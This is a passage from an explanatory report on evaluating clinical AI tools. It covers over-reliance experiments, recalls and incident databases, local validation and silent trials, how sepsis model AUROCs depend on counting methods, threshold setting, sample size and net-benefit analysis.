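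The Ohio State researchers call their version of this approach Joint Activity Testing. People work with the tool on difficult cases, including some where the tool does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it fails. The researchers admit that this is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone. They are also developing software for such tests, so they have an interest in promoting them, but their reason for avoiding a single average is sound.

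Cusacovich and colleagues measured benefit and over-reliance in the same test. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated suggestions in every consultation, but doctors saw them only in consultations chosen at random. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of the others. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not.

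Without the hidden suggestions, the researchers might have blamed the AI for all the shared errors, including those that doctors would have made anyway. The remaining 17-point gap could be due to chance. The comparison may also make the tool look better than it is, because the unaided doctors could not look anything up, and at least one researcher is affiliated with the company that makes it.

A physical simulation can include more of the job. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors assessed six simulated sepsis patients by examining a mannequin and reviewing the data. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse then asked them to prescribe fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. A hospital could extend this design by using its own nurses and recording whether they question an unsafe prescription, since the nurse carrying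 out an order may catch an error that the doctor has accepted.

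## What recalls and incident reports show about where failures concentrate

Few organisations have time to test a new tool for every possible failure, so they want to know which failures are most common in practice. Experiments cannot show this, because researchers choose which errors to plant. Recalls, regulators' files and public lists of AI incidents record failures that happened in use. To show from these records that failures cluster in one place, an analyst needs a count of failures, a count of uses and a consistent way of assigning causes.

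### Why the tool with more reports may be safer

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw count of incidents mixes three things:

reports = uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

Suppose two tools help emergency nurses decide which patients to see first. The figures are invented.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
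|---|---|---|
| Reports in a year | 50 | 10 |
| Uses in a year | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| Reports per 100,000 uses | 10 | 50 |
| Share of failures that staff report | 20% | 5% |
| Failures per 100,000 uses | 50 | 1,000 |

Tool A has five times as many reports as tool B but fails a twentieth as often per use. The number of times each tool is used explains only part of this difference. The rest arises because staff rarely report tool B's failures, and in practice hardly anyone knows what share of failures is reported.

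Self-driving cars are not decision support, but they offer a real example because their mileage has been estimated. US crash reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars' mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. They pieced the mileage together from company and industry announcements, but the crash rate would still have fallen unless the true 2025 mileage was below about 108 million.

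Incidents can be harder to count by cause than by use. If a nurse ignores a correct alert after 50 false ones, one analyst may record a user error and another a badly chosen alert threshold. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues that comparing incidents across a population requires a common taxonomy and reporting system, and describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage.

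### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Medicine has the most systematic records. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared the FDA's list of 950 cleared AI devices with its recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) a total of 182 times. According to the makers, 109 recalls concerned diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 concerned a delay or loss of function. These labels don't identify the underlying cause. A wrong reading, for example, could come from a faulty sensor, a software bug or patients unlike those in the training data.

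Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the same route. Part of that gap may arise because many AI devices are too new to have had a later recall. Using a method that allows for short follow-up, Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of AI devices have a first recall in their first year, another 3.1% in the next two years combined, and 1.7% in the two years after that. Recalls of AI devices therefore concentrate early, though the comparison with other devices is less certain.

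Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of maker, year of clearance and medical specialty. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but 98.7% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. The companies may also sell more units, and a fault is more likely to be found in a device used in 2,000 hospitals than in one used in 20. The study did not count how often devices were used, so it cannot separate these explanations. Wider use could also contribute to the link between missing validation and recalls, because recalls of unvalidated devices involved more units on average. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

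*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that makers had recalled 43 of them.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold difference shrank once Ren and colleagues took other characteristics into account. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped (1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%). Both analyses link missing evidence with recalls, but the size of the effect is unclear. Buyers may also learn less from a clinical study than they expect. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices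 cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that researchers had evaluated only three of the cleared devices on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

The type of product made a larger difference. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but 2.1% of standalone software products. Recall figures may therefore be a better guide to failures in scanners and monitors than in risk scores and written advice. Makers can also fix software through updates that they do not label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues could not count those updates.

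The two studies rank causes differently. Among the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 12 had reports of problems with how people used them, 11 of problems with the software's operation and 10 of problems with its output. These differences are too small to rank the causes. The two studies also used different records and categories, so together they do not show which cause is most common.

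### Adverse events reported to the FDA

Makers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which stores the reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of them and a home blood-glucose meter for 275. The four largest product types in their breakdown add up to 82% of the reports, which conflicts with their statement that fewer than five devices produced over 98%.

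This concentration does not show that the two products are dangerous. Some of the glucose-meter reports describe user mistakes, such as inserting expired test strips, and Babic and colleagues suggest that the two makers may simply be diligent about reporting. A platform for remote heart-rate monitoring had only two reports, but in both the reported problem was a failure to send emergency alerts to the intended people.

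The reports are also poor evidence of cause. MAUDE lists two deaths among users of the glucose meter, but neither report gives any reason to think the meter caused the death. It also lists an injury to a patient after a heart-scan analysis wrongly cleared them, but the manufacturer traced that error to a human analyst. None of the 943 reports states where the event happened, and 73% do not state whether a health professional reported it.

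Adverse events are hard to count because one report can cover many. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study of summary reports on all kinds of medical devices, in which 6,308 reports covered 159,503 events. Manufacturers had entered "1" as the event count on 423 reports that covered more than one, which hid 11,902 events.

The missing count of uses also matters in a more recent case. TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before its maker added machine learning in 2021, and at least 100 since then, which describe injuries to at least 10 people. The rate rose from about three reports a year to about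 25. If surgeons' reporting habits stayed the same, their use of TruDi would have to have grown roughly ninefold to explain the rise without any loss of safety. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says no credible evidence links the AI to injuries, and the FDA's reports cannot settle the question.

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports across all AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026). At least 115 cite software or algorithm problems, according to Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. MAUDE has no place for many of the failures specific to AI, so this 8% share does not show that software causes few failures. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 patients an 80% risk of a disease and only 30 have it. The tool is badly miscalibrated,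 but none of the 70 mistaken warnings counts as a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% risk may still be healthy. Babic and colleagues point out that such errors show up only across a large group, while MAUDE collects reports one event at a time. For the same reason, its reports would usually not reveal a poorly chosen target or a change in the mix of patients.

### What public incident databases contain

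Public databases cover every sector but depend mostly on the news. In 2026 the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers, held 1,460 incidents. The OECD's monitor, which uses language models to sort news articles, held 9,218. It groups articles within a four-day window, so a later article about the same event can create a second entry.

A small group of people submits most of the reports in the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and that most contributors submit stories they happen to come across. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that one person had submitted 23% of the incidents published by May 2024. The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times were the most common sources. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), such databases overrepresent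 large, English-speaking companies.

Agarwal and Nene could not count the AI Incident Database's entries by sector because the database did not record sectors. AIAAIC, a similar list, did. Of its 905 incidents, 21.3% concerned media, entertainment, sport and the arts, 9.5% concerned cars and 8.3% politics. Health, policing, welfare and defence were all outside the top seven sectors, so each had at most 35 incidents, or under 4%. This is weak evidence that tools in these sectors fail less often, because a journalist can try out a chatbot at home but has no such access to a welfare office's risk score.

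An analyst can learn about wrongful arrests from the policing entries, but not how often facial-recognition searches lead to them. Mengesha and colleagues found six entries for 2024 about wrongful arrests that followed facial-recognition errors, covering between 15 and 71 people. Seven federal agencies had made about 60,000 facial-recognition searches by April 2023, but nobody systematically counts searches by state and local police, who do most of this work. Mengesha and colleagues therefore declined to say whether the risk per search was rising or falling.

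### A classification of systems that do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues sorted AIAAIC's entries by cause. They kept 283 of more than 800 cases, all dated 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had led to the reported harm. They labelled these cases in several rounds, merging labels until they had four groups.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
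|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The inputs have no plausible link to the target, or the necessary data cannot be obtained | Software that claims to detect criminality from a face |
| Engineering failures | Developers choose a bad design, build it carelessly or leave out safeguards | A smoke detector that users could switch off by accident with a wave |
| Failures after deployment | Conditions change, someone attacks the system or people use it in unplanned ways | Las Vegas police using unsuitable photos in almost half of a year's facial-recognition searches |
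| False claims | Sellers overstate what a product can do or sell it for the wrong purpose | Amazon promoting face recognition to police with a lower confidence threshold than it later said they should use |

Raji and colleagues chose examples to illustrate each group and did not report how many cases each contained, so the classification shows how systems fail but not how often. Classifying a particular incident also takes judgement.

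In 2014 the BBC revealed that some international students in the UK had paid others to take their English tests. ETS, the company that ran the tests, used voice recognition to look for more cases and classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and 39% as questionable. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, lacked the expertise to check these results but began cancelling the visas of people with invalid tests. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates applied to the invalid results, between about 340 and 10,000 of them would have been wrong. Of the 12,500 people who appealed, 3,600 won, though only some did so by disproving the accusation.

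Raji and colleagues treat this as a design failure, because far more effort went into finding cheats than into protecting innocent students. But it also fits the description of a missing safeguard, because the ministry acted on results it could not check.

Idaho began building a formula in 2011 to limit how much Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, would spend on each person with a developmental or intellectual disability. Some people's allowances fell sharply. When civil rights lawyers asked why, the state said the formula was a trade secret, but a court later ordered its release. The developers had discarded two thirds of their historical records because of data-entry errors and nonsensical values, and had based the formula on the rest.

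Raji and colleagues call this an implementation failure. They also list it under missing safeguards, because the officials who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula's results. If analysts may record only one cause per incident, they could classify either case as a faulty model or a failed human check, so a chart of causes would depend partly on who compiled it.

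### Failures that never reach the records

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that an incident must pass through to enter a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and disclose it, and then the people running the database must pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of the incidents reaching each stage got through it, fewer than 2% would enter the database.

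Many failures go unreported because nobody checks the decision, as when a bank refuses a loan. Patients passed over by the cost-based care-management score could not compare their scores with other people's, so it took researchers with access to the whole dataset to find the bias. Amsterdam found the bias in its welfare model by testing for it. Clinicians may ignore a tool they find useless, and Babic and colleagues note that nobody would then have reason to file a report.

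Other people notice the harm but can do little about it. The Idaho recipients needed a lawsuit to learn how the state had calculated their allowances, and a person who has just lost benefits or a visa may be unable to pay for one. Secrecy hides further cases, especially in defence. The strike on the school in Minab became public because so many people died, but if a tool wasted a patrol's time or directed analysts to the wrong building, the public might never find out.

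Harm spread thinly over many cases is perhaps the easiest to miss. If a tool delays treatment by an hour for 1% of 200,000 patients, 2,000 people wait longer, but each delay looks routine. Incident counts can also understate a large failure. Michigan's MiDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud, and a database might list them all as one incident.

### What partial records are still good for

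Defenders of these records can argue that a biased count is still useful. Each confirmed incident shows that a failure is possible, and Mengesha and colleagues use the databases as a lower bound on harm. They add that trends are more reliable than totals if the bias stays constant. If a database captures 5% of incidents every year, twice as many entries means twice as many incidents. But a famous case can attract reporters and raise the share to 10%, which would double the entries even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

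In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that incident databases cannot measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and how often they report failures. They propose that panels of experts combine database entries with their knowledge of the field to judge how far a type of incident has developed, much as health officials track a disease from incomplete reports.

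For a buyer, the records work better as a checklist than as a product ranking. The recall studies give a hospital reason to ask for clinical evidence and to watch a new device most closely in its first year. The descriptions in individual reports can be even more useful. A hospital can learn almost nothing from two reports of undelivered alerts about how often the heart-rate platform fails, but they are reason enough to send test alerts to every ward before relying on it.

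## Testing a tool on local data before it is switched on

A hospital can find out how well a sepsis model would perform on its own wards by testing it on the hospital's own cases, which is called local validation. Recalls and incident reports do not provide this information. The UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, calls local validation an "essential activity" in its guidance *Planning for local validation and integrating a digital technology*, although the law does not require it.

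The usual sequence is to test the tool on stored records, run it silently on live cases, set an alert threshold, check the results for different groups and, if necessary, re-tune the model. Researchers have put Epic's two sepsis models through most of these steps.

### The vendor's figures

Patel and colleagues pooled 11 independent results for Epic's first sepsis model, covering 922,754 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), well below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. Epic's model for identifying patients near the end of life scored 0.76, compared with a reported 0.89, but its deterioration index scored 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported. Nine of the 11 sepsis results come from the nine-hospital study described earlier and the other two from the University of Michigan. The pooled figure is therefore good evidence that Epic's range was too optimistic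 for those hospitals, but it is not a reliable guide to how the model would perform elsewhere.

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. The spokesperson said that hospitals can tune the current sepsis model to their own patients, that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems, and that Epic already advises customers to validate its models locally.

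That validation, by Wong and colleagues, covered 227,091 hospital encounters and supports Epic's claim of improvement. The second model outperformed the first at all four health systems, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84, but the results still varied a great deal. The last two columns of the table show the alert threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases, and how many of its alerts would then be correct.

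| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that is present when patients arrive than sepsis that develops during their stay. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. A fifth hospital could use this to guess which of the four it most resembles, but it would have to test the model on its own data to find out how well it works there.

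### From stored records to live cases

Testing on stored records is the easiest way to start, because the hospital already knows how those cases ended. It can run the model on last year's admissions and learn within weeks whether the scores distinguish its own septic patients from the rest. But stored records differ from the data a live tool receives.

Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how much this matters. Their model predicted which inpatients at the University of Michigan would develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. They tested it on stored records from 2019–20, then ran it silently from July 2020 to June 2021 on 26,864 hospital stays, hiding the scores from the clinical team. The drop in performance has two parts:

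total drop = (stored 2019–20 − stored 2020–21) + (stored 2020–21 − live 2020–21)

The first bracket compares two years of data from the same database, so it reflects changes in patients and care, including those caused by the pandemic. The second compares two versions of the same year's data, so it reflects differences in how the data reached the model, which accounted for most of the drop.

Records took between a day and a week to reach the research database, and software cleaned them on the way, whereas the live feed delivered them within eight hours. Staff may also backdate an entry. If a nurse takes a patient's temperature at 8 a.m. and types it in at noon, the stored record shows an 8 a.m. reading, but a live model running at 9 a.m. could not have used it.

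The AUROC fell only from 0.778 to 0.767, which could be due to chance. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0), worsened more clearly, from 0.163 to 0.189. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC would have missed most of the change.

A silent run in Toronto revealed a much worse fault. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on stored images but 0.50 in the silent run on 523 kidneys, because the model flagged every one.

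The researchers first suspected that differences in the patients were the cause, since these children were younger than those in the training data and differed in which kidney was obstructed. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, which look much the same to a person but contain slightly different pixel values. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. They had found this fix by experimenting on the same images, so they retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidneys, where its AUROC was 0.91.

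Silent running can also expose a badly chosen test population. A researcher using stored records might include only patients who stayed at least three days, but nobody knows on the day of admission who those patients will be. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for connecting models to live medical records, warns that this kind of error is common. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* adds that a silent run tests whether scores arrive in time and whether staff could cope with the number of alerts.

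*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer reported checking the model's outputs against what was wrong with the patients on site. No formal guidelines for such trials exist, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Melissa McCradden, one of the reviewers, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

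A hospital that already relies on an older tool may struggle to run a silent trial of its replacement. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study depended on sepsis alerts for patient care, so the researchers evaluated the second Epic model after it had gone live. Its alerts might have made the model look more accurate by prompting doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which count towards the definition of sepsis. The share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four systems, which suggests that any such effect was small.

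### One model, three AUROCs

A sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for two days has almost 200. Evaluators have to decide how to count these scores before they calculate an AUROC. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) showed how much this choice affects the result in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran the second Epic model silently at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, from August to October 2024. Of the 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 (3.3%) involved sepsis. The hospitals used the general version of the model, which had not been tuned to their patients.

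The researchers first counted each stay once. They used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for initial testing, the model flagged 62% of sepsis cases, and 14.5% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

They then counted predictions. At every hour from the second onwards, they took each patient's highest score in the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The average was 0.62, and only about 4% of alerts were correct.

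Finally, they simulated a common remedy for excessive alerts by muting the model for eight hours after each alert. The AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance.

The same scores can give very different results. Suppose a patient's score rises above the threshold at hour 2 and stays there until sepsis begins at hour 20.

| Method of counting | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 1 | 0 |
| Every hour | 8 (hours 12 to 19) | 10 (hours 2 to 11) |
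| Every hour, with muting | 1 (hour 18) | 2 (hours 2 and 10) |

Counting by stay leaves out the ten early false alarms because it uses only the eight hours before sepsis began. Ward staff could not pick out those hours in advance, since they don't know when a patient will fall ill. With muting, the false alarms at hours 2 and 10 silence the model for most of the period when an alert would have been right. Early false alarms are common in patients who later develop sepsis, and Tuttle and colleagues think this is why muting hurt performance so much.

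Differences in length of stay also inflate the first method's results. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours and those with sepsis for 6.8 days, so most patients without sepsis had little time to reach a high score by mistake. Many had probably come to the emergency department with minor complaints, which makes them easy to rank below those with sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues grouped predictions by location at Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

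The overall AUROC per prediction was 0.84 at Mass General Brigham, much higher than the 0.62 at Tufts, although both studies looked eight hours ahead. Mass General Brigham had trained the model on its own patients, which may explain part of the gap. Differences in averaging may explain another part. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, and scores were also highest soon after arrival. When predictions from all hours are pooled, this pattern raises the AUROC. Tuttle and colleagues removed this effect by comparing patients only with others at the same hour after arrival.

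A hospital should choose the method that matches what staff will do. If a high score puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, one result per stay is reasonable. If every alert interrupts a nurse, the hospital needs to know how many interruptions are justified. In Wong and colleagues' study, staff would have had to deal with four to eight alerts for each one followed by sepsis at any time in the stay, but 21 to 35 for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The AUROC of 0.53 is harder to interpret because muted patients count as unflagged, even though a nurse who answered the first alert might still be watching them closely.

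### Setting the threshold

An alert threshold that works at one hospital can be badly wrong at another. Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, while Michigan needed 14. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's than it needed to catch 60%.

The hospital can compare thresholds by calculating net benefit:

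net benefit = (true positives − *w* × false positives) ÷ number of cases

Here *w* is the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of one correct alert. At Tufts, a threshold of 25 flagged about 20 stays per 1,000 correctly and about 120 wrongly. If staff would accept nine false alarms to find one case, *w* is 1/9 and the net benefit is 20 − 13, or about 7 per 1,000, equivalent to finding seven cases with no false alarms. If they would accept only four, *w* is 1/4 and the net benefit is 20 − 30, or −10, so the hospital would do better with no alerts than with alerts at that threshold. The calculation overstates the tool's benefit because it counts patients whom doctors would have recognised anyway.

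A small change in the threshold can also change which patients the tool flags. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose tests to run before deployment, including one for this problem. Shifting the threshold changed up to 49% of the model's decisions on almost 100,000 US hospital records of patients with diabetes. A hospital that gets such a result should be wary of treating a patient just above the threshold very differently from one just below it.

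The best threshold depends on which patients the hospital includes in the test. Across all visits to Mass General Brigham, a score of 9 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, and the AUROC was 0.89. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the best threshold was 18 and the AUROC was 0.75. The AUROC was higher across all visits largely because in 68% of them the patient went home from the emergency department, almost always without sepsis. If the hospital planned to show alerts only to ward staff, it would need the figures for admitted patients.

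The hospital should also count the patients who never receive a usable score. Epic advises customers to disregard the second model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition during that time, and Wong and colleagues left them out. A model that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only 42% of all cases. An alert would have given little warning for the excluded patients anyway, but a manager who read "60% sensitivity" would probably not expect the figure to leave them out.

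### Checking different groups

Once the hospital has a threshold, it can check how well the tool works for different groups at that threshold. The Tufts results by age show why this check matters.

| Age | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% |

The model missed about two thirds of sepsis cases in the youngest group, although it ranked those patients well. A lower threshold for this group would find more cases, and because specificity was 99%, the hospital could accept some extra false alarms. In the oldest group, the model wrongly flagged almost a third of the patients without sepsis. It also ranked this group less well, so raising the threshold would reduce false alarms only by missing more cases.

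Sensitivity differed less by race, ranging from 57% to 63%. Tuttle and colleagues describe the model's performance as similar across racial groups, but only 77 of the cases were Black patients. The model's sensitivity for these patients was 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 70%, so the study could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points.

### How many cases a test needs

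Sensitivity depends only on the patients who have the condition, so a test on thousands of patients can still be too small. If a tool catches a proportion *p* of *n* true cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Suppose the tool catches 12 of 20 cases, or 60%. The standard error is 0.11, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 81%. The tool might miss most cases or catch four in five. If it catches 120 of 200, the standard error is 0.035 and the interval runs from 53% to 67%, which is narrow enough for most decisions. Ten times as many cases make the interval only about three times narrower. At the Tufts base rate of 3.3%, a hospital would need about 600 stays to get 20 cases and 6,000 to get 200.

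Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 cases and ideally 200 or more. Calibration needs especially large samples. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model for Covid-19 patients, each with 100 patients. Among people with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100%. Riley and colleagues regard 100 and 200 as starting points, because the number needed also depends on the model and the setting. They advise researchers to decide how narrow an interval they need and calculate the sample size from it, and they provide free software for the calculation.

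Small groups can produce results that look more certain than they are. In the second Toronto trial, the model caught all six obstructed kidneys in girls, and Kwong and colleagues report a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. Their method repeatedly resamples the data, and resampling six successes can only produce successes. A standard exact method puts the lower limit at 54%. Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests help guard against this kind of false certainty because they can return "inconclusive" as well as a pass or a fail.

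### Re-tuning

If the model ranks local patients poorly, changing the threshold will not help much, and the hospital may need to refit the model to local data. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth whose AUROC was only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries at a new site. Refitting it to local data raised the AUROC to 0.75.

Re-tuning in effect creates a new model, so the hospital has to test it again on cases not used in the tuning. Mass General Brigham trained the second Epic model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023 and tested it silently on patients from 2024.

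It is unclear how much tuning improves the Epic model. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study tuned it first, so we can't tell from their results how it would have done untuned. At Tufts, the untuned version had an AUROC of 0.86 when counted by stay, which is in the middle of the range for those four systems. This might mean that tuning adds little, or that Tufts has patients who are easier to rank by risk. A hospital could find out by running both versions silently on the same patients.

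### Small organisations and outdated tests

Tuning and testing a tool locally takes data and staff that many organisations lack. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic recommends tuning its second sepsis model on at least 35,000 encounters. Dutta and colleagues' study included two small hospitals, which together had 11,215 visits and 102 sepsis cases in 24 weeks. At that rate, each hospital would need, on average, almost three years to collect enough encounters for tuning and almost two years to see 200 sepsis cases. Silent running also takes technical work; for example, the Michigan researchers had to build their own live data feed.

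These limits are a good reason not to expect every clinic to run a full validation study, but a much weaker reason not to test at all. A small test cannot distinguish a sensitivity of 55% from one of 65%, but it can detect a broken data feed. On stored images, the Toronto model had correctly cleared 69% of unobstructed kidneys. At that accuracy, the chance of it wrongly flagging ten unobstructed kidneys in a row would have been less than one in 100,000, so a test on ten ordinary patients would have been enough to show that something was wrong.

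Small hospitals can get more precise estimates by pooling their cases with those of similar hospitals or by using outside help. The University of Melbourne, for example, offers a service that designs validation studies and silent trials for research teams. A shared service can supply statisticians and software, but each hospital still has to check its own data feed, since a fault like Toronto's may exist at only one site. The seller can also do some of the work. NICE's *Piloting digital technologies in a health or care service*, guidance for England's health service, says that if there is little evidence from settings like the buyer's, the developer should have plans to produce it.

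A local test also describes only the period in which it took place, and a new laboratory system or software update can immediately make its results out of date. Hospitals can address this by repeating the checks, but the frequency has to suit the number of cases. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC every week and found no drift, but they had about 240 sepsis cases a week, whereas each of the two small hospitals had about two. A hospital of that size could check weekly for missing inputs and sudden changes in the number of alerts, and review sensitivity once a year or after a major change.

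Repeated checks become harder to interpret once staff can see the scores, because alerts can then change the outcomes, so results from the silent period are worth keeping as a baseline. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many proposals for monitoring models and withdrawing those that fail, but few studies of hospitals doing either in routine practice.

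## Whether decisions and outcomes improve

A hospital can use a silent run to measure how many patients a tool would flag correctly and how many wrongly. To decide whether the alerts are worth having, it also has to weigh the benefit of a correct alert against the harm of a false one. It can learn whether patients do better only by studying the tool in use.

### Weighing correct alerts against false ones

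Sensitivity and specificity do not show whether a tool does more good than harm, as *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* points out. The net benefit formula from the last section puts both on one scale. The weight *w* that it gives to false alarms depends on p, the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and n is the number of patients. A doctor can estimate p by naming the largest number of patients they would send for a biopsy to find one cancer. If the answer is ten, p is 10%.

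For a patient whose risk is exactly p, acting and not acting are equally good, so the expected benefit of acting, p × B, equals the expected harm, (1 − p) × H. Here B is the benefit of a true positive and H is the harm of a false positive. The ratio H/B, called *w*, therefore equals p/(1 − p).

The sepsis tool in the opening example raised 18 correct and 97 false alerts per 1,000 patients, 30 of whom had sepsis. The table compares the tool's net benefit with that of checking every patient. Checking nobody has a net benefit of 0.

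| Risk at which acting is worthwhile | Harm of a false alarm relative to the good of a correct alert | Net benefit of the tool | Net benefit of checking everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/99 | +0.017 | +0.020 |
| 10% | 1/9 | +0.007 | −0.078 |
| 20% | 1/4 | −0.006 | −0.213 |

When p is 10%, the tool is worth as much as finding seven ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. At 20%, the ward would be better off without it, although the alerts are the same. The tool stops being useful when p rises above 15.7%, its positive predictive value, because too few flagged patients are then ill to justify acting on an alert. When p is below 1.4%, the share of unflagged patients who are ill, a check is so little burden that the ward should check everyone.

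Doctors disagree about p, so researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of values of p, which gives a decision curve. A tool is promising if its curve lies above the curves for treating everyone and treating nobody across the values that doctors consider reasonable. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) says that these plots are still widely misunderstood.

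As at Tufts, this calculation includes ill patients whom doctors would have recognised anyway. If ten of the 18 were such patients, the gain is only eight, and at a p of 10% the net benefit falls from +0.007 to −0.003.

### Why an accurate tool can change nothing

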